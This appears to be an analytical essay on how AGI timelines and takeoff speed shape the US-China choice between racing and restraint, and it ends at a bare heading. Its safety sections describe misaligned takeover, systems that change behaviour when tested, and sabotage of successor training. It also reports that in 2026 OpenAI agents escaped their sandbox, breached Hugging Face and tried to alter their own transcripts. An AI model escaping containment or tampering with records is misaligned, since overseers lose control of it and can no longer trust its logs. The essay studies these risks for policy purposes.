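# How AI timelines and takeoff speed shape the choice between racing and restraint

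## What timelines, takeoff speed, racing and restraint mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The United States, China and a few laboratories are spending heavily to build it. Each must decide how fast to develop it and whether to slow down, either alone or by agreement with the others. Nearly every argument about that decision involves forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how quickly AI will improve after that.

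### AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how demanding they are. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Others focus on a single ability, automating AI research, because it would speed up everything that comes later.

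*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes eight definitions of AGI. Language models drafted most of the text, and researchers at the think tank RAND checked it before RAND published it. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for an even chance of the full automation of labour.

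A low bar for what counts as AGI brings its date forward and lengthens the time between AGI and whatever comes next. Two people who expect the same systems in the same years can therefore report different timelines and different takeoff speeds if they define AGI differently.

On many accounts, the next step is superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The route usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and so on.

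### Date, speed and continuity

Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. A short timeline puts it within about five years. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. In an early essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months and slow if it took years or decades. Most people still use the words roughly that way.

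Different measures of takeoff speed can disagree, though. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured how quickly AI capability rises. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), looked at economic growth. According to Sarma and colleagues, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster world growth than any living person has seen.

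The two measures diverge when capability rises inside laboratories before anyone outside puts it to use. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across manufacturing. Software spreads faster than wiring, but Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, still expected a gap. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent to doing more than 95 percent, provided that it was aligned. The most important changes would then happen inside laboratories, where a rival government could see least.

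Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the last, so that someone extrapolating from the past would have predicted it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses roughly this definition. Continuous progress can still be fast, as Davidson's figures show. His best guess was that automating all cognitive work would require 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) as automating a fifth of it. He also thought that the effective compute used in the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold a year in that period, and might grow a hundredfold. Going from a fifth to full automation would take a little under six years at a steady fivefold rate, and two years at a hundredfold rate.

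The gap may also be much smaller than 10,000-fold. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs about ten times the training computation. If a step of that size is enough, computation growing a hundredfold per year would get there in six months, even if the growth is perfectly smooth. Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance of a takeoff in under a year even without any jumps. His estimates are guesses from 2023, and he called several of his numbers fragile, but the arithmetic above does not depend on them.

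The reverse is also possible. A sudden insight could lift AI to human level overnight, with only slow gains after that. If progress is continuous, a government can learn something about next year's systems from tests on this year's. The speed of progress determines whether it has time to act on what it learns.

The term "slow takeoff" is also misleading, because a slow takeoff brings powerful AI into the world sooner. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that if a slow and a fast takeoff reach human level on the same date, AI is more capable at every earlier point in the slow one.

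Setting continuity aside, date and speed give a grid of four cases. Each would look quite different from inside a government.

| | Slow takeoff (years) | Fast takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline (within about five years)** | Today's agencies meet AGI with today's laws, but then have years of visibly improving systems in which to regulate, bargain and watch rivals catch up. | AGI and superintelligence arrive within one term of office, officials depend on the laboratories for most of what they know, and there may be time for only one big decision. |
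| **Long timeline (a decade or more)** | AGI looks like earlier general-purpose technologies, and policy can follow effects that officials have already observed. | Officials have many years to prepare for a crisis that lasts months, without knowing when it will start or which country will be ahead. |

### Why early tends to go with fast

The four cells are not equally likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AGI arrives later.

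Timelines and takeoff speed are linked partly through the feedback loops by which AI can improve AI. It can do so through better software, better chip designs or more chips. These loops run at different speeds, and developers will probably automate the quicker ones first. An intelligence explosion that starts in 2027 would therefore run mostly on software, which needs no new factories. One that starts in the 2040s would be more likely to depend on industrial output.

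The other reason is that timelines and takeoff speed both depend on how hard it is to increase intelligence. If every step up is difficult or expensive, AGI comes late and the steps beyond it come slowly. Davidson's model gives a sense of how strong this effect might be. His median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, and with that median he gave a takeoff of under a year about a 25 percent chance. With a median of 10^31, which would also mean an earlier AGI, the chance rose to about 40 percent. He found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model without assuming a requirement of at least 10^38. The link is loose, though, since even with the lower median there was a 30 percent chance that takeoff would last more than three years.

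Forethought also describes how the rest of the world would differ depending on when AI research is fully automated. If that happens by the end of 2027, the developer is very likely to be one of the current American front-runners, and no binding international agreement will be in place. By 2035 the United States is still the probable leader, but China has a substantial chance. By 2045 the two are about equally likely to lead. A government planning for late AGI is therefore planning for different rivals and institutions, as well as a more gradual takeoff.

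In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) wrote as OpenAI's chief executive that short timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang, which is computing power that accumulates while development is held back and allows a sudden jump when it resumes. This can be true alongside Forethought's claim that early AI goes with a fast takeoff, because the two claims answer different questions. Forethought compares possible worlds in which AI is easier or harder to build, which nobody chooses, while Altman compares what developers might do within one world, where they can build now or wait while chips accumulate. If both are right, a late date suggests a slower takeoff when it results from the difficulty of building AI, but may not when it results from a moratorium.

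### Racing and restraint

Racing means accelerating development to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival, and giving up some safety to do so. Restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or halting development. Both are matters of degree, and many actual policies mix them.

Racing can be as mild as the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further in 2024, proposing a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. A racer can also try to hold the other side back. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has stressed actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues, who collect these examples, think this kind of race is dangerous.

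Restraint has a similar range. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A cap on growth would go further. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman had already suggested that the most advanced developers might one day agree to limit how fast they increase the compute behind new models. A single company can also pause part of its own work, as OpenAI did in 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The strongest form of restraint is a general moratorium.

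The actors do not divide cleanly into supporters of racing and supporters of restraint. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its admirers called a generational leap, around the same time that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American laboratories increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary and that none of them can risk slowing down alone.

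US officials have been no more consistent. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Yet Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026).

China's role is the most disputed. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes experts who say the two American sides disagree only about method and both want to contain China and keep the US lead. The size of that lead, and whether it could matter, are also disputed.

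### The puzzle

Suppose a government believes that AGI is two years away and that superintelligence will follow within months. An adviser who favours racing will argue that whoever gets there first may gain a decisive advantage, one great enough to overcome any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, so a delay of six months could lose everything. An adviser who favours restraint will answer that the methods for controlling AI will be much the same in two years as they are today, and that a takeoff of a few months leaves no time to correct a mistake. Hurrying would use up the only margin for safety. The same forecast makes each adviser more confident in the policy they already preferred.

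If the forecast changes to AGI in 2045 and a takeoff that lasts decades, both advisers relax. Short timelines and fast progress make it more dangerous to lose a race and more dangerous to lose control of the technology, so the forecast alone cannot settle the argument. It can still change what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. But whether a forecast moves someone toward racing or restraint depends on whether they believe that a lead of months can be turned into lasting power, that developers can control what they build in a hurry, and that a rival would match a slowdown rather than exploit it.

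People take four main positions on these questions. Advocates of racing argue that if AGI is near, the safest outcome is for their own side to reach it first, with enough of a lead to set the terms. Advocates of restraint argue that a near AGI is the strongest reason to slow down, because a hurried race would most likely end with a system that nobody controls taking over. Those who expect slow, continuous progress doubt that any lead will be decisive, but disagree about whether the result will be a balance that states can manage or an endless arms race. A fourth group would move quickly now, while there are few leading developers and the overhang is small, and slow down only when superintelligence is close.

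## The case for racing when AGI is near

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a long essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the United States has to reach superintelligence before China does. The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't."
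2. It is close. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives his dates as about 2027 for AI that can do any remote job, and about a year later for vastly superhuman AI.
3. A rival will build it whatever the United States does. He told Americans to plan for "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort".
4. A rival's victory would be intolerable and perhaps permanent, because a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would face "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions".

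He concluded: "If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all."

### What depends on the date and what on the speed

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual rate of progress, a two-year lead in superintelligence would become a 20-year lead in weapons, roughly the gap in the Gulf War, while a two-month lead would become a 20-month lead, which is seldom enough to decide a war.

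A lead of a few months can therefore be decisive only if takeoff takes less time than that. Aschenbrenner drew the same distinction, writing that in a rapid intelligence explosion, months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He thought the superhuman systems might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. He also thought a lead of a couple of years would be enough to disarm a nuclear power, but other strategists dispute this.

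If superintelligence is near, deciding whether to race becomes urgent and there is less time for alternatives such as a treaty, though a distant superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty was unlikely to hold in any case, an argument that depends on a fast takeoff. He argued that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained little. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by secretly breaking an agreement.

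The claim that China will build superintelligence regardless is in tension with the claim that superintelligence is close. If AGI arrives in 2027, China has to build it with roughly the chips it has now. Aschenbrenner's answer was that China could steal American algorithms, because he thought security at American laboratories was so poor. He expected those algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. China might also steal the weights of a finished model, the numbers that training produces, and start its own intelligence explosion with fewer precautions. A faster takeoff would make any single theft more valuable.

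Whether a Chinese victory would be intolerable is a political judgement that depends little on either forecast. The judgement matters only if whoever builds superintelligence can control it.

### A lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to slow down at the critical moment, rather than go as fast as possible all the way to superintelligence. Developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. Others call this "burning the lead." A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it is three times as long as a two-month lead.

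He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on who could have the technology. This is the strongest form of the case for racing, because it treats safety as a reason to get ahead.

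It also requires a lot of the leading government, whose officials would have to know how long their lead was and then give some of it up while they still feared losing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current Trump administration would do this, because it has said it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment.

### The argument in Washington

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) reached a similar conclusion five months after Aschenbrenner. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes how its "Manhattan Project-like program" would work. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human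 minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence.

The Commission argued that whoever leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. The same chapter put the United States ahead of China in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

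Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, defended it as a precaution in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for US intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead. This is a reasonable way to treat a threat that is hard to observe, but no evidence of Chinese weakness could overturn the assumption, so it is no help in judging how much risk a race is worth.

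Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. He acknowledged risks, but his main answer was that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". That explains why he would prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but it doesn't address what happens if neither government can control what it builds.

By 2025 the Commission's first priority was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. But American officials still talk about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will keep leading China "and all others". Mark Zuckerberg made the same case in business terms in an August 2026 remark about slowing rivals.

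Trump's slogan presupposes the decisive advantage and includes no date. Aschenbrenner needed his forecast of 2027 to justify emergency measures, but a politician can call for victory on any timeline. The government's terminology is also weak evidence of its forecasts. In November 2026 the Commerce Department published *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, which calls advanced AI chips "super intelligence" chips, although nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

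### Whose side time is on

America's clearest advantage is in compute. The Commission called the gap with China "substantial" in its 2026 report, according to Stan (2026) in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*. Chips from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind those from Nvidia and AMD, and China also trails in memory, chipmaking tools and software.

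American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* credits China with advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, and describes compute as one of the few inputs that are both scarce and controllable. The United States therefore has its best chance of winning the race if AGI arrives soon, while limited access to chips still holds China back.

Over a decade or more, China could make up the difference. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips in 2024, a few generations behind the best, and Aschenbrenner estimated that these gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's. He did not think the cost would stop China, because making the chips, including their memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20 percent of what Nvidia charges, and the chips are 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. Chip manufacturing is thus at most about 12 percent of the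 total. If it cost three times as much, the data centre would cost up to 24 percent more. If it cost ten times as much, the total would about double, which a determined state could afford.

China also has an advantage in electricity. Aschenbrenner thought power would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

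These sums don't account for how many chips China can make. Aschenbrenner called its chip output a critical open question, but saw "a very reasonable chance" that it could produce 7-nanometre chips at large scale within a few years. In December 2026, two and a half years later, two members of the USCC argued that China's domestic capacity was still insufficient to meet demand. They were advocating tighter export controls, but their assessment is consistent with the gap in the annual report.

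China may gain from using AI as well as from training it. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how open models, which anyone can download, reduce the compute that factories need to use AI. The factories then generate industrial data that rivals lack. Even successful controls on training compute might not prevent this advantage, but it takes years to build and would matter little if AGI came in 2027. Forethought's estimates of who would lead at each date follow the same pattern.

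If time favours China, Americans who want to race have reason to prefer an early AGI and to distrust a pause. A moratorium that stopped large training runs but let chip factories keep expanding would reduce the American advantage every year. China might welcome a slowdown for the same reason. That would make it a more plausible partner for an agreement, but would also give American hawks reason to suspect that it only wants time to catch up.

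### Where export controls fit

Export controls lengthen a lead without requiring the leader to work faster. They are therefore compatible with both racing and caution, since a developer with a longer lead can use some of the extra time for safety. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith called compute China's "principal chokepoint" and warned that the advantage would last only if American and allied policy preserved it.

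Timelines affect whether export controls are worthwhile. The controls hurt Chinese developers now, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry. In 2023 China's State Council, or cabinet, cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance, as the USCC noted in 2024. If AGI comes within a few years, it will arrive before most of the new chip factories do, but if it takes twenty, the controls may have helped create a stronger competitor.

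Takeoff speed affects how much a temporary chip shortage matters. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds treat recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, as central to the debate over controls. If AI can do AI research, the country with more chips can run more automated researchers, who then find better ways of using its chips. A gap in compute could widen by itself over a few critical months. Without that feedback loop, a country with fewer chips would reach each level of capability later.

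Chinese firms have found ways around the controls, for instance by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia. The Commission had warned about such "leakage" in 2024. The Commerce Department's new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need additional licences.

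By this standard, the United States has raced half-heartedly. According to Stan, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips under licence in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them. A government that expected AGI within two years would have had little reason to allow those sales. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, and that he did not expect export controls to loosen.

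### Kreps: racing to end the uncertainty

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly toward AGI, but not for the sake of winning. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she contends that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while nobody knows how close anyone is to building it.

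Kreps starts from the security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis described it. When a state cannot tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive, it assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, which alarms the rival in turn. It may even decide to strike early rather than face a stronger enemy later. AI makes this worse because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily inspect code, data or private computing clusters. The longer this ambiguous period lasts, she argues, the more chances states have to miscalculate, and faster development would shorten it.

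Kreps also expects AGI to help, because governments could use it to simulate how an adversary would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might lead to escalation. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She imagines separate national and commercial systems with shared protocols, since she considers a single AGI under the United Nations unrealistic.

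All of this requires moderate openness. Governments would have to see one another's test results and roughly how much compute each developer uses. Kreps concedes that a country that discloses alone could put itself at a disadvantage, so she suggests small, verifiable steps such as tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use.

Kreps's argument is weakest if AGI is near. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity to shorten. If AGI is two years away, that period will be short whatever anyone does, and going faster will shorten it by only months. The historical crises she cites, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, also fit her argument poorly. The atomic bomb already existed in 1945, and its arrival did not end the uncertainty about what each side had or would do.

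Her case is also hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's. He wanted American laboratories to keep their secrets from China, while her argument depends on rivals seeing enough to be reassured. A secret race could make the ambiguous period shorter but more dangerous. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expected AI that could do almost every computer-based job by the end of 2027, and feared that competition would lead developers to neglect safety. The volume's editors thought the disagreement would probably depend on whether he was right about competition's effect on safety, and on whether competition also makes openness less likely.

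### Whether China is racing and the United States would win

Critics have most directly attacked the premise about the rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race are still missing. They also note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in exaggerating the threat.

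Advocates of racing reply that China could start at any time. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI, and compared the country to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. A House committee went further in November 2026, alleging that Beijing was using legal purchases, smuggling and fraud to gain control of "the full AI stack", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling* (2026). That month the USCC noted proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models.

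This evidence shows that China wants advanced AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, but not that it is racing to AGI. A government that mainly wanted better factories and a stronger army would also buy, smuggle and protect the technology.

The more important disagreement is about what would make China race. Aschenbrenner expected its leaders to react to the technology itself, as they saw AI automate software engineering and companies build trillion-dollar clusters. If so, American restraint would not keep China out of the race for long. Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race might push China into one. In that case, a Manhattan Project for AGI would help create the threat used to justify it. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe, which a later section examines.

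Even if there is a race, the United States might lose it. Brundage judged in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. If China can steal what American laboratories produce, faster American progress also means that China gets AGI sooner. Aschenbrenner accepted this and made securing the laboratories his first recommendation. His argument supports acceleration only once they are secure.

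China might also attack before the United States finished. Aschenbrenner expected strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before that rival pulled irreversibly ahead, and he hoped that offering China a deal would prevent a desperate attack. But he proposed making the offer when the United States was clearly about to win, which is also when China would have the most to fear from waiting.

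An American victory could be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner shared the worry and hoped that the American constitutional tradition would restrain whoever held that power. But it might not, because leaders with the robot soldiers he describes would no longer need people who could refuse an order.

His best reply to these objections is that stopping might be worse, because it could leave the decision to a rival with fewer scruples. This reply works only if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can control a superintelligence built in a hurry, it matters little who builds it first. Opponents of racing argue that the race itself makes such a loss of control more likely.

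## The case for restraint when AGI is near

The most direct reply to Aschenbrenner accepts his main premises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should want to avoid a race, regardless of how likely a loss of control is.

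### The trap

Military advantage is relative, and if AI improved gradually, rivals could roughly keep pace by running their own projects. Much of the technology would spread across borders anyway. Rivals would also see early who was going to win, which would give them time to steal the research or attack the leading project. A decisive advantage therefore requires a leap too fast for anyone to respond to and large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.

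Such a leap would probably come from an intelligence explosion, and Katzke and Futerman argue that developers are most likely to lose control of AI during one. Control methods that worked on one system might fail on a successor that is orders of magnitude more capable, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A race also gives them a reason to move people and chips from control research to capabilities research.

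The consequences would also be worse. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. Nuclear weapons need people to launch them, but much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to act by itself. If it stopped obeying its owner, the owner would be as vulnerable to it as any enemy.

Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, a danger Aschenbrenner also recognised. Katzke and Futerman think a safe system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designing one would take not only engineering but also political philosophy and public oversight, which a fast, secret project would have little room for. They also expect a race to raise the risk that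 a rival attacks first.

The first step is the weakest, because a leader might pull away gradually if its rivals could not get enough chips, and it would then have years to test each new system. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely because an alert rival would interfere long before it had lost. That is plausible, but it assumes that governments are well informed. But Aschenbrenner cannot appeal to a gradual lead, because he expected AI to go from human level to vastly superhuman in about a year.

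### Why speed makes control harder

Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like during training, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system may therefore act differently once people start using it. Rendall and colleagues add that leading systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Some failures will therefore appear only after deployment, when people have to notice them, find their causes and fix them.

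A fast takeoff would leave little time for this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Their estimate is based on limited historical data about how research effort turns into better software, and it assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows progress.

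In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Outside investigators published their account in August. If AI progressed ten times faster, a month-long investigation would span what is now ten months of progress, and the agents would probably be obsolete before anyone had explained what they did.

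Chan and colleagues also worry that as AI does more of the research, people will lose the expertise to spot mistakes, and that a misaligned system could secretly sabotage the training of its successors.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing undermines safety. A developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range. Tests can show when the frontier is about to leave the range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A race makes stopping harder, so it reduces the value of much existing safety research, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden goals.

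Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each system before a stronger one replaces it. A laboratory could make up for this by doubling the share of its resources that it devotes to safety. But if it started at 10 percent and development went ten times as fast, it would have to devote all of its resources to safety.

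That arithmetic assumes a given share of resources produces the same amount of research each month, which would not be true in an intelligence explosion. The automated researchers that speed up capabilities could also work on safety. Advocates of racing also argue that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so a slowdown would delay their work.

It is hard to know whether to trust the automated researchers' work. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research, but say nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. The first AGIs might also be too weak to solve alignment, and systems strong enough to solve it might already be dangerous.

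Some kinds of protection would stay slow even with advanced AI. AI could design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person after another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that advances in machine learning cannot speed up legislation, public debate or agreements between rivals very much.

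A short timeline leaves less time for this work before AGI arrives, and a fast takeoff leaves less time afterwards. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research. An AGI that arrives in 2040 leaves time to spare, but one that arrives in 2028 comes about eight years too early. If takeoff then lasts a decade, researchers might still catch up before superintelligence. If it lasts six months, they almost certainly won't, unless they can trust AI to do most of the research.

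### What the winner would gain

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would be decisive, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring dominance. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but advocates of racing seem to assume that at some point a lead of just one level is enough to dominate.

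A large lead may be hard to get and to keep. Followers can steal the leader's work or copy it, which is usually easier than discovering something first. On a widely used five-level scale of security, AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five would reliably stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and the factories to make them take time to build even with better software.

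An intelligence explosion might still give one country a large lead before rivals could react. But that country would gain a decisive advantage only if it controlled the AI. A faster explosion could produce a larger lead, and it would also raise the chance that no human controls the AI.

Solving alignment would by itself prevent only one of the five catastrophes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, a takeover by misaligned AI. Someone could still use an obedient system to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war. Rapid disruption could weaken one institution after another until society broke down. Competition could also push people to hand more and more decisions to AI, each for sensible reasons, until they no longer controlled anything important. The winner of the race would face most of these dangers along with everyone else.

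Together, the two papers pose a dilemma for advocates of racing. Progress fast enough to make a small lead decisive would be very dangerous, while slower progress would leave less to win. But progress could be slow enough to manage and still give the leader military and economic benefits, without allowing it to dominate anyone. Many people in Washington may want only that kind of lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

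Rendall and colleagues distinguish three risks of a race: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Past arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new, and it means both countries could lose to the technology.

This third risk also depends on the least careful developer. If many groups can build superintelligence and one wrongly decides it is safe to go ahead, the others' caution may not help. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, but the survey suggests why one country's restraint might not be enough.

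### An agreement to stop

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted a treaty based on this view. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

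The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Some existing models took more than the limit to train, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using current AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, though its drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations could achieve what takes 10^24 today. A cap on computation alone would therefore stop working, and ordinary computers might eventually be powerful enough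 to be dangerous.

The coalition would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and there was wide agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

Advocates of restraint also want to start early, so short timelines give them their own reason to hurry. Developers cannot reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Waiting would also leave more AI chips in more places and give states time to build secret facilities.

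Restraint would have considerable drawbacks. The world would give up some of the benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments would gain new powers over researchers and data centres, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues consider these drawbacks preferable to the risk of extinction. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

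Those numbers support taking the danger seriously, but justifying a halt lasting decades also requires assuming that developers could not reduce the danger enough by slowing down. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to their plan.

### If the rival races anyway

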